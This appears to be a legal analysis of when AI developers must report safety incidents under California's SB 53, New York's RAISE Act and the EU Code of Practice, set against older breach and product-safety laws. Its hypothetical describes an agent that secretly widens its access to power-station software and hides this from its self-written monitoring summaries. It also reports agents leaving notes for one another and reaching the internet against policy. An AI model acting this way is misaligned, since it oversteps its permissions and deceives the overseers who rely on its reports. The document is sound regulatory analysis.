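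The Code is broader than the exemption, because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the act, so a fine for failing to report an incident the act doesn't cover would be hard to justify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

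## How do older reporting laws decide when a company knows?

Older laws on data breaches, faulty products and hospital errors start the reporting deadline at very different points. A listed American company has to report a cyberattack only after it concludes that the attack matters to investors. A Californian hospital must report a patient's allegation of sexual assault within a day, whether or not it believes the patient. The table is ordered roughly from the latest start to the earliest.

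| Rule | Operative words | Deadline | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, cyber incidents at listed companies | "determined by the registrant to be material" | 4 business days | Not specified; in practice, whoever decides on disclosure |
| GDPR, personal data breaches in the EU | "after having become aware of it" | 72 hours | The company's, with little allowance for internal delays |
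| EU Cyber Resilience Act, exploited software flaws | "that it becomes aware of" | 24 hours for an early warning | Not specified |
| FDA, medical devices | "information, from any source, that reasonably suggests" a link to harm | 30 days | Any employee's |
| US consumer products | "information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerous | 24 hours | That of any employee able to see its significance |
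| HIPAA, US health records | "by exercising reasonable diligence would have been known" | 60 days at most | That of any staff member or agent except the wrongdoer |
| California hospitals, sexual assault | "including allegations of sexual assault of a patient" | 24 hours | As for HIPAA |

The order is rough because a clock can start early for two different reasons. The medical-device rule requires very little evidence, but someone at the company must have it. Under HIPAA, the clock can start before anyone at the company knows about the breach.

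### The company's own decision

Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a security researcher emails a listed company that runs clinics in the United States and Germany. She writes that hackers are selling its patients' records, and she attaches a sample. The company's security staff think the sample is a fake. Under the SEC rule, the four-day filing period has not started. If the staff change their minds and the company determines on 15 March that the breach is material, it must file by 19 March.

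The SEC deliberately chose not to start the deadline at the incident or its discovery, because a company often can't judge materiality on the day it discovers an incident, according to *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023), which Erik Gerding wrote as an SEC official. The main safeguard against delay is an instruction to make the materiality determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident." When the SEC adopted the rule, its examples of unreasonable delay included postponing the meeting of a committee that has to decide and extending the company's internal deadlines during an incident. A continuing investigation doesn't justify delay either, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*.

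These safeguards work against a company that is slow to decide, but not against one that sincerely decides wrongly. Under the instruction, time runs from the discovery of the incident, so a company convinced that the researcher's sample is fake can argue that it has discovered nothing. The SEC could reply that any competent check would have shown the records were real, but the rule doesn't require much investigation. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that when a breach happens at a supplier, a company doesn't have to make inquiries beyond its regular channels with that supplier.

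The rule doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies* advised companies to make sure that news of an incident quickly reaches the team that decides on disclosure. In an earlier case, a journalist told First American, a title insurer, in May 2019 that a flaw in its software had exposed hundreds of millions of documents. The executives who wrote the company's public statements didn't know that its own security staff had found the flaw months before. In 2021 First American paid the SEC a penalty of nearly $500,000 because it lacked procedures for getting such findings to those executives. The SEC did not treat the staff's knowledge as starting a deadline. No published case appears to have depended on the date of an Item 1.05 determination.

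### Reasonable certainty after a short investigation

Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considers a company aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). If someone else tells the company about a possible breach, the company may carry out a short investigation, during which it doesn't count as aware.

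The guidelines' examples show how much depends on the evidence an outsider provides:

- A stranger receives a customer's data by mistake and sends the company proof. The company is aware at once.
- A customer receives an email that impersonates the company and contains real details of his account. The company may investigate briefly, and it becomes aware when it finds the intrusion.
- A criminal claims to have hacked the company and demands a ransom. The company becomes aware when it has checked its systems and confirmed the attack.

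If an employee loses an unencrypted USB key, the company may never learn whether anyone read the data on it. The company must still report the loss, because losing the data is itself a breach and the company knows it no longer has the data.

In the clinic example, the 72 hours could start on 1 March if the sample plainly matches the company's own records. If it doesn't, the staff have a short time to look further. If they investigate properly and in good faith and find nothing, the company is not aware of a breach, even if the researcher turns out to be right. But the company would struggle to defend the start date it claims if it called the sample fake without comparing it with its records.

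The guidelines don't specify how many days a "short" investigation can last. Mauricio Tavares asked about this during the consultation, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, and also asked whether a company has to prove the date it became aware.

A company may accept that a breach happened but argue that it doesn't have to report it, since Article 33 of the GDPR exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. That argument gives the company little extra time. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* notes that separate EDPB guidelines tell companies not to wait for a full risk assessment before they notify.

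#### Twitter and Booking.com

Two fines depended on when a company became aware. In the first case, an outsider told Twitter's bug bounty programme on 26 December 2018 about a bug that had made some users' protected tweets public. Lawyers at Twitter's American parent company recognised a possible data breach on 3 January. The Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users' data, didn't hear about it until 7 January, because staff had forgotten to add its data protection officer to the internal ticket. The subsidiary reported the breach the next day, and Twitter counted the deadline from 7 January. Ireland's Data Protection Commission held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 in December 2020.

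The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting 22 days late that fraudsters had tricked hotel staff into giving them access to guests' bookings. The company filed its report on 7 February 2019, but the regulator counted the deadline from 13 January, when the company had already heard about the problem.

Both regulators interpreted "having become aware" more broadly than its literal meaning. Twitter's subsidiary did not know of the breach on 3 January, but the regulator held it responsible for a reporting process that failed, which comes close to constructive knowledge. In both cases, however, the breach was real, so neither regulator had to decide what would happen if a company promptly investigated a tip and rejected it in good faith.

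#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU now applies the same test to software flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" they become aware of. They must first send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

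In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance that interprets "becoming aware" consistently with the EDPB's guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must assess a suspicious signal without delay, and becomes aware once that first assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that a vulnerability has been exploited. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to refer to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

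The act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. If a researcher proves that anyone with a laptop can open a smart lock, and the manufacturer agrees, the manufacturer still has nothing to report under this rule. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations* cites the Commission's FAQ, under which flaws found through good-faith testing are not reportable without such evidence. SCHUTZWERK reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency took the same view in September. Even published instructions for exploiting a flaw aren't enough if nobody has observed an attack.

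If the researcher instead claims that burglars have already used the flaw, the manufacturer must investigate promptly. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting deadline. Under the Commission's test, however, such a message usually starts the assessment, and the deadline starts only if the message contains convincing proof. A manufacturer that assesses the claim honestly and remains unconvinced has no deadline.

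The act doesn't specify whose awareness counts inside the company. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reports that the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need to keep their own records of the date. The duty is only weeks old, and no authority appears to have announced a penalty for late reporting.

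### Information that suggests a problem

Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule 21 CFR 803.50, a medical device manufacturer must report within 30 days of receiving information, from any source, that reasonably suggests its device *may* have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It can't wait for reasonable certainty. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

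Suppose a doctor writes to the maker of an insulin pump that the pump gave a patient a fatal overdose, but the company's engineers suspect that the patient set the dose wrongly. The company still has to report the death, because the letter reasonably suggests that the pump may have contributed to it. Another provision treats user error as one way a device can contribute to harm.

The company can avoid reporting only if it has information from which a person qualified to make a medical judgement would reasonably conclude that the pump did not contribute. A sincere belief that the pump did not contribute is not enough, nor is a failure to confirm the doctor's account. The company must keep the information that supports its conclusion on file. Filing a report does not mean admitting that the device caused the harm, and the regulations let the manufacturer deny this in the report.

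The FDA counts from when *any* employee becomes aware of a reportable event. If the doctor mentions the death to a sales representative on 1 March, the 30 days start that day, even if the complaints department doesn't hear about it until April. For the five-day rule, the relevant employees include managers of technical staff and people whose job is to collect reports of harm.

Outside findings also mattered in the case against Olympus Medical Systems, which pleaded guilty in 2018 to offences arising from missing reports about infections linked to one of its endoscopes and agreed to pay $85 million. Among other things, the company had failed to update the FDA after an independent expert examined a device involved in an outbreak at a Dutch hospital. The case involved no close dispute about dates, because Olympus never properly made the reports.

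The US rule on consumer products, 16 CFR 1115.14, is unusual in setting time limits for an investigation. A firm has information once an employee who can be expected to appreciate its significance receives it, and the rule normally allows five working days for it to reach whoever is responsible for reporting. The firm may then investigate for up to ten working days, or longer if it can show it needs more time. After that, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Once the firm has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a dangerous defect, it must report within 24 hours, though it may deny in the report that the defect exists. In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld a penalty against a company that had waited too long to report while customers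 complained that its juicers were shattering.

### What diligence would have revealed

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, counts its reporting deadline from "discovery" of a breach, the same word California's AI law uses. A company must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering a breach of their records. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time. The rule, 45 CFR 164.404, defines discovery as the first day the company knew of the breach or would have known of it through reasonable diligence.

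In the clinic example, suppose a diligent company would have matched the researcher's sample to its own records by 3 March. HIPAA would treat the breach as discovered that day, so notices would be due by 2 May at the latest, even if the staff sincerely believed until June that the sample was fake.

The company is also treated as knowing whatever any member of its workforce or any agent knows, except the person who committed the breach. If a billing clerk had noticed the intrusion in January and told nobody, the 60 days would have started then. Whether an outside contractor is an agent depends mostly on how much control the company has over its work. If the contractor is not an agent, the company's time normally starts when the contractor tells it.

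HHS also explained in its 2009 commentary on the rule that the time allowed for reporting starts when a company first knows of an incident, not when it finishes investigating, even if it is unclear at first whether the incident meets the definition of a breach. If someone has used or disclosed records in a way the law forbids, the rule presumes a breach unless the company demonstrates a low probability that the data was compromised.

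Sentara Hospitals tested that approach in a dispute that began in 2017, when a patient complained about receiving a bill containing somebody else's information. Sentara had sent 577 patients' details to wrong addresses but reported only eight of them, because it believed that a mailing without a diagnosis or other medical details was not a breach. It held to that view even after HHS told it otherwise, and in 2019 it paid $2.175 million to settle. Sentara knew what had happened and was wrong only about the definition of a breach, but its disagreement did not protect it. Because it settled, no court ruled on the point.

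HHS's first settlement over late notice was simpler because nobody seriously disputed the date of discovery. Presence Health discovered on 22 October 2013 that paper schedules listing 836 surgical patients were missing, and it told HHS 101 days later. It paid $475,000 in 2017.

### When an allegation is enough

California's reporting statute for hospitals is about as brief as SB 53. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires a hospital to report an "adverse event", such as surgery on the wrong patient, within five days after the event "has been detected", or within 24 hours if it is an ongoing urgent threat. The statute doesn't define detection.

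*Section 70971* of the California Code of Regulations, a California Department of Public Health regulation that took effect in January 2022, defines detection as the discovery of an adverse event, or the reasonable belief of a discovery. It also repeats almost word for word HIPAA's language about reasonable diligence and the knowledge of staff and agents.

Hospitals objected that they can't report events they don't know about. The California Hospital Association (2020) proposed deleting the clause on diligence, so that the deadline would run only from when a hospital actually knew of an event. The California Department of Public Health refused, replying in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2021) that nobody can detect an event without being aware that it exists. This answer is weak because the definition also covers events that nobody had noticed.

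One commenter asked the department whether a hospital detects an event when it learns what happened or when it decides that the event fits the legal definition. The department saw no need to distinguish between the two, because a hospital that discovers an event must use reasonable diligence to work out whether it qualifies.

The rule on sexual assault, the California Code of Regulations' *Section 70972* (2021), goes furthest by requiring hospitals to report an assault on a patient, "including allegations," within 24 hours. Several hospitals asked the department to remove allegations or to allow three to five days to check them. The department kept the 24-hour deadline, reasoning that an assault is an ongoing threat to the patient's safety.

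If a patient tells a nurse on Monday morning that an orderly assaulted her in the night, the hospital must report the allegation by Tuesday morning, even if it has video proving that the orderly was on another floor. The allegation is itself the reportable event, and the nurse's knowledge counts as the hospital's. The hospital can include the video in its report to dispute the allegation. The department then decides whether the report is "substantiated" or "unsubstantiated", terms the regulation defines.

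When a law doesn't define "detected", a hospital and its regulator can count the deadline from different dates. In 2010 the department fined Lucile Packard Children's Hospital $250,000 for reporting late that a computer holding more than 500 patients' records had gone missing. The fine came under a related law on breaches of patient privacy, which also gave hospitals five days from detection. The hospital reported the loss after concluding that it would not recover the computer, but the department counted from an earlier date. The hospital appealed and later settled for a much smaller sum.

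### How far these rules can guide the AI laws

Older rules on hospitals and data breaches can show what ordinary words have meant to regulators, though courts don't have to read an AI law the same way. They are most helpful on whether a company must have classified an event before its deadline starts to run. HHS and California's health department both count from discovery of the facts, while the SEC's rule expressly counts from the company's own conclusion about the event. SB 53 counts from "discovering" an incident and has no wording like the SEC's, so the comparison supports starting the 15 days when a developer knows what happened.

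The older laws give less support for reading a duty of diligence into "discovering." HIPAA's discovery rule explicitly includes that duty, so a developer can argue that California's legislators could have used the same wording but didn't. The hospital rule is a better precedent because the health department added diligence to a statute that mentioned only detection. But the department did so by regulation, and Cal OES has no clear power to do the same.

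New York's belief trigger most resembles the product-safety rules, under which the deadline starts despite a company's sincere doubts if the information weighs against them. But the FDA's threshold is lower. A device maker must report when its product *may* have contributed to harm, whereas New York requires facts that justify believing an incident *has* occurred. A court that applied the FDA's practice unchanged would therefore start New York's 72 hours too early.

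Older reporting laws offer the strongest guidance in Europe, where the Code of Practice also starts its deadlines when a company becomes aware of an incident. In July 2026, the Commission applied the GDPR's test for awareness to software flaws. It will probably read the Code the same way and allow a short investigation before the deadline starts running, which would delay a report by days rather than months.

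The American rules on products and health records are consistent with the general law of agency on whose knowledge counts. The health department's reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because it relied partly on a doctrine that makes licence holders responsible for their staff, and AI developers don't need a licence.

Two of the older rules cover dangers that have not hurt anyone, because their definitions of a reportable event include those dangers. A device maker must report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and a seller must report a dangerous defect even if nobody has been injured. The older rules do not make a disputed capability reportable under the AI laws.

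## When does an outside researcher's claim count as the developer's knowledge?

An outside researcher's claim counts as the developer's knowledge when it contains facts the developer can check, or when the developer's own checks turn up those facts. Until then, the developer knows only that someone has made an allegation. In New York, a well-documented email can start the 72-hour reporting period before the developer agrees with any of it. In California, the 15-day period probably doesn't start until the developer accepts what happened.

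Suppose an energy company uses a frontier model as an agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) to maintain the software in its power stations. The developer monitors the agent through summaries the agent writes of its own work. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, researchers working with the energy company email the developer to say that in six sessions in February the agent gave itself wider access to the control software and hid this from the developer. They attach the energy company's records of the sessions, including a working note in which the agent mentions leaving the change out of its summary.

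If the researchers are right, the agent deceived its developer's monitoring in ordinary use. That is a critical safety incident in both states if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. But neither side can prove the deception alone. The researchers can see what the agent did to the software but not the summaries the developer received, and the developer didn't see what happened inside the power stations.

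### From the first email to the final decision

When someone at the developer opens the email, the developer learns that the researchers have made an allegation and whatever the attachments establish. If the researchers had written only "your agent is hiding things from you", the developer would have learned nothing about its model. But session numbers, times and commands, if genuine, are the kind of facts New York's belief trigger refers to.

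It also matters how the sender knows. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a trade association's guide to the state's older cybersecurity rule, explains that a company's determination can come when its own technicians confirm a hack or when a supplier tells it about a breach at the supplier. The developer has more reason to check the researchers' claim before believing it, because they are describing someone else's model, while the supplier is describing its own systems.

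The next stage is triage, when staff decide whether the claim is worth investigating. They can look up the six session numbers in about an hour. If the numbers match real sessions from that customer, a hoax becomes very unlikely, because a stranger could hardly have guessed them. Staff can then check whether any of the six summaries mentions the wider access, which requires no experiment. If the developer leaves the email in a queue for three weeks, it remains ignorant mainly because it chose not to look.

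In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must look for such claims themselves, so a claim that appears only in a research paper should also reach triage. They must also give third parties clear channels for reporting incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

By 09:00 on Thursday 4 March, an engineer has compared the six summaries with the energy company's records and found that none mentions the change. She has also rebuilt the customer's setup and run the agent 40 times. In three runs it left an important change out of its summary, but it never widened its own access, so she has reproduced only part of the claim.

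A rerun tests what the model tends to do, whereas the law asks about something that happened in February. The 37 clean runs are weak evidence against the researchers, since a rare deception is still a deception. If the dispute were about a capability, the reruns would be the main evidence. Here the old records matter more, and the reruns mostly help to explain them. (The reruns can't be incidents themselves, because the engineer designed them to elicit deception.)

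On Friday 12 March, the safety team writes a memo concluding that the agent probably deceived the monitoring on purpose, and that an agent with hidden access to power stations demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The product team disagrees because it thinks the agent simply drops details when it summarises long sessions.

The memo contains a new judgement but no new facts about the agent, so it has little effect on when New York's deadline started to run, although it is strong evidence of what the facts already justified concluding. It may matter more in California, because whether the agent deceived anyone or just wrote poor summaries is partly a question about what happened. A developer that sincerely believed until 12 March that the summaries were just poor can argue that it hadn't discovered a deception before then.

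A safety team member who loses this argument may be able to take it outside the company. California's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition of these incidents for whistleblowers, reproduced by FindLaw, is broader than the one for company reports. It covers models below the frontier threshold and thefts of weights that cause only property damage. Some employees are therefore protected even though their work concerns events the company would never have to report.

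On Friday 26 March, a committee determines that a critical safety incident occurred. By then, nobody has learned anything new about the agent for at least two weeks. If the committee had decided that no incident occurred, New York's reporting clock would have kept running as long as the facts from 4 March justified believing there was one.

### Evidence that both sides can cite

The safety team and the product team disagree about the same six sessions. More evidence might not resolve their disagreement, as a large 2025 biology trial illustrates.

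Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and one of the two groups also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

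A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model could cite those figures, since the group with AI help did slightly worse. But so few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion.

They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Outside researchers could quote the 1.4 and add that the group with AI help was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the trial tracked. The developer could reply that the range includes the possibility that AI help had no effect or made success less likely.

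Results also depend on what testers measure. In a computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI help roughly quadrupled beginners' odds of answering correctly and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. It made no clear difference on one benchmark, which asked for long answers about virology. The two studies don't contradict each other, because answering questions is much easier than keeping cells alive, but each side in a dispute will prefer the study that supports its position.

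The trial's comparison fits the law well, because both states exclude publicly available information from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The group that had only the internet shows roughly what a beginner can do with that information. On this evidence, reasonable people could disagree about whether the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help or none, but they could not easily conclude that the models gave the "expert-level assistance" in the legal definition.

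The trial doesn't justify extending that conclusion to a model released in 2027. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not suitably estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, and newer models may help more. The trial was also far too slow to settle a dispute before a reporting deadline. It ended on 22 August 2025, and its results are dated 18 February 2026.

A developer's own statements can be just as ambiguous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI stated that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first model at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

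Both statements were about a capability, so neither started an incident deadline. If the same words had described an incident, the two possible start dates would have been 25 days apart, which is longer than California's reporting period. Someone arguing for the earlier date could say that companies don't usually interrupt their own work over a possibility they consider remote. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" describes the limits of its tests. A company may be unable to rule something out without believing it, for example if it thinks the chance is 5%.

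The later date seems right if the phrase "cannot rule out" is the only evidence. The answer would be different if OpenAI's staff had already seen test results that clearly supported the critical level, because a reasonable person would rely on those results, however cautiously the company described them. There is also a practical reason not to treat the phrase as an admission. If it started a legal deadline, lawyers would remove it from the next announcement, and the public would learn less.

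### Confirmation, credibility or a short investigation

A good argument for counting only confirmed claims is that it avoids many mistaken reports. Suppose a developer receives 200 allegations of incidents a year, of which two are true. If one false allegation in ten looks credible at first, counting every credible claim produces about 20 mistaken reports along with the two real ones, and Cal OES must review them all. Requiring confirmation also fits the ordinary meaning of "discovering", and it prevents a competitor or short seller from starting a legal deadline with a plausible email.

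However, only the developer can confirm a claim like the one about the power stations, because the summaries are on its servers. If it never opens them, it never confirms the claim, so this rule would give the most time to the developer that checks the least.

The argument for counting a credible, reproducible claim as knowledge is that an unnecessary report only requires the developer to fill in a short, confidential form, while waiting for confirmation of a real incident could leave a deceptive agent inside a power station for weeks. Developers would also gain much less by not investigating, because the deadline would start once staff had read the researchers' evidence.

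Its obvious weakness is the 20 mistaken reports. A less obvious one is that outsiders can seldom make such a detailed claim unless a customer shares its records, so control of the logs still affects who can trigger the deadline. A developer might respond by making customers promise not to share them. "Reproducible" should mean that the developer could check the claim against its own records. If the agent had to repeat the behaviour, a deception that happened once would never count.

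Under a short-investigation rule, the developer gets a few days to check a claim, after which the law presumes that it knows whatever a careful check would have found. European data-breach guidance already allows a short investigation, and the American rule on consumer products includes a similar presumption. If the investigation rules out nine in ten of the 20 false alarms, the developer files about four reports a year, half of them real. The developer no longer benefits from leaving its logs unread, because the presumption applies anyway. Both state legislatures also wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" (the wording in finding (p) of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it). This gives the rule some support, though a finding can't add a presumption to the statute.

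The presumption works only if someone can later work out what a careful check would have found. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's concern that, by the time a provider becomes aware of an incident, information about what led to it is often scattered and easily overwritten. If the developer deletes the agent's summaries after 30 days, nobody can compare them with the energy company's records. The investigation also needs a fixed length, or developers and regulators will disagree about how long it should take.

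No single approach fits all three existing laws. New York's act, which starts the clock when a developer has grounds for belief, comes closest to counting a credible claim, but the evidence must be good enough to justify belief and not merely investigation. The act allows no separate period for investigating before the clock starts, so a developer that takes five days to check a convincing claim before reporting misses the 72-hour deadline. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November 2026, tells companies to assess whether the clock has started while they investigate and not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

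California is closest to requiring confirmation, though only of the facts, and the EU will probably allow a short investigation.

### The deadlines in the power-station case

California's general rules for counting days also move a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day (Code of Civil Procedure, section 12a). These rules should apply to SB 53, which has no counting rule of its own.

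Section 25-a of New York's General Construction Law has a similar weekend rule, but it covers periods counted from a particular day. The RAISE Act counts hours from the moment of the trigger. A developer could argue for the extension, but legislators who choose 72 hours over three days probably want the weekend to count. The table therefore gives the New York deadlines without an extension. It assumes each event happened at 09:00 New York time.

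| If the clock started with... | New York, 72 hours | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' email, Monday 1 March | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Tuesday 16 March |
| The partial reproduction, Thursday 4 March | Sunday 7 March, 09:00 (Monday 8 March if the weekend rule applies) | Friday 19 March |
| The staff memo, Friday 12 March | Monday 15 March, 10:00 | Monday 29 March (the fifteenth day is Saturday 27 March) |
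| The determination, Friday 26 March | Monday 29 March, 09:00 | Monday 12 April (the fifteenth day is Saturday 10 April) |

The 72 hours end at 10:00 on 15 March, an hour later by the clock than they began, because New York's clocks go forward an hour on 14 March. A sensible developer would still file by 09:00.

In New York, the 72 hours most likely started on 4 March. By then the developer knew that the sessions were real, that all six summaries had left out the wider access, that the agent had written about leaving it out, and that the software ran power stations. Those facts would justify believing that the agent had deceived its developer and that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack was materially higher. The product team's explanation is possible but doesn't account well for the working note.

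The Attorney General could argue for an earlier start. If staff matched the session numbers and opened the summaries on the afternoon of 1 March, the developer had nearly all of these facts then, and the report was due on the afternoon of 4 March. This argument is much weaker if nobody compared the two sets of records until the engineer did, because New York's trigger requires the developer to *learn* the facts, and until the comparison it had only the researchers' half of them.

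In California, a developer had until 19 March to report if it accepted on 4 March that its agent had deceived it. If its managers sincerely believed the product team until they read the memo, 12 March is the better start date, and the report was due on 29 March.

Suppose the developer waits for its committee's determination and files the same report in both states at 08:00 on 29 March. In New York, the report is just in time if the determination started the clock, but about three weeks late if the engineer's findings did. In California, it is on time whether the memo or the determination started the clock. The developer could therefore have complied with California's law and broken New York's on the same facts.

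### Danger, an outage and a bare capability

The 24-hour deadline for warning an authority applies in both states if the researchers' email adds that the agent can still switch off pressure alarms at a power station where people are working.

| If the developer discovered the danger on... | The 24-hour warning is due by... |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Friday 5 March, 09:00 |
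| Friday 12 March, 09:00 | Saturday 13 March, 09:00 |
| Friday 26 March, 09:00 | Saturday 27 March, 09:00 |

The developer might reply on 1 March that it has already withdrawn the agent's access to the alarms. If its evidence is a summary the agent wrote, that reply becomes very hard to defend on 4 March, when the engineer finds that such summaries leave out important changes. Staff who know about the alarms can hardly deny the risk after that, so 5 March is the most likely deadline. A developer that waited until after a weekend to warn anyone would be in a very bad position, even if the general rules about weekends allowed the delay.

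If the product team is right that the agent only writes poor summaries, there was no critical safety incident and the 24-hour reporting duty does not apply, even though the workers would be in just as much danger.

In Europe, it matters much less whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Suppose the energy company also supplies part of Belgium, where a power failure on Saturday 27 February destroyed several large transformers. The researchers blame the agent's hidden changes. If the disruption was serious and irreversible, the Code of Practice's two-day deadline applies. The deadline is the same whether the agent deceived people deliberately or summarized its work poorly, as long as its changes caused the failure.

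If the email and the developer's customer records clearly show the involvement on 1 March, the report is due on Wednesday 3 March. If the developer needs until 4 March to check, the two days end on Saturday 6 March. A 1971 EU regulation on calculating time limits (No 1182/71) would extend that to Monday 8 March, but it governs acts of the EU's institutions, and it isn't clear that a voluntary code counts as one. Either way, the deadline passes before the safety team finishes its memo. In California and New York, a power failure that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars probably isn't reportable as mass harm, so those deadlines still depend on the deception.

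The result is different if the agent never hid anything from the developer in the real power stations. Suppose the researchers only found, in a copy of the customer's setup, that the model would leave such changes out of its summaries. No incident deadline would then start in California, New York or the EU, even if the developer reproduced the finding on 4 March, judged it likely on 12 March and formally accepted it on 26 March.

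The finding could still lead to a report, because it gives the developer a good reason to search its real deployments, and one genuine case there could start a reporting deadline. If a large developer uses the same model internally, the finding might also appear in its next summary of catastrophic risk. According to National Law Review, New York's guidance calls for these summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the one covering March 2027 would normally be due on 30 April.

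### Reports made directly to the state

The researchers could also send their evidence to Cal OES or to New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT opened its portal for developers on 10 November 2026 and will also accept reports of suspected incidents from the public, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

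If the researchers tell only the state, the developer doesn't know about the claim and its 72 hours haven't started. They may not start for a long time, because both offices can choose whether to review a report from the public. Suppose DIGIT reads the report and calls the developer on Tuesday 9 March. If the official mentions only a complaint, the developer knows that someone has made a claim. If she also sends the session records, the developer has the same evidence as if the researchers had emailed it that day, and the 72 hours could end as early as Friday 12 March. Researchers who want the 72 hours to start soon should therefore send the developer the same records they send the state.

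Sending both also makes delay less attractive, because a developer that knows the state has the session records can no longer hope that the matter will stay private. Officials can compare the researchers' copy with the developer's eventual report. They would still lack the developer's own summaries, which the reporting sections of the two acts don't give Cal OES or DIGIT the power to demand.

Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, California may send reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says that DIGIT may pass the public's reports of suspected incidents to other government authorities. One likely recipient is New York's Attorney General, who announced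 an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review.

The researchers may hear little after filing a report. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and neither act requires the office to tell them what it decided. Each office must publish an annual report with anonymised information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, but its incident data covers only incidents the office has reviewed.

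Officials will also have trouble judging a technical claim that the developer disputes. DIGIT is a very new office, and WRFA described Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, as its first full-time hire. The office may get help from a research centre that Governor Hochul opened at Binghamton University. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT on reviewing companies' safety frameworks, though Infobae doesn't mention incident reports among its tasks. If DIGIT asked the centre to test the researchers' claim and sent the developer results that supported it, the developer would have a second set of outside evidence and would find it much harder to call the first set a mistake.

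## How can a regulator show when a developer knew?

A regulator can show when a developer knew of an incident by finding the dated alerts, tickets and messages in which the developer's staff recorded the relevant facts, but the developer holds nearly all of these records. In the Hugging Face breach, the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company connected its models to the attack. A 15-day reporting deadline would have ended between 10 June and 4 August, depending on which date it was counted from.

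### The Hugging Face dates

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. In May, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant to supply them with software. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw that agents were getting internet access OpenAI had forbidden.

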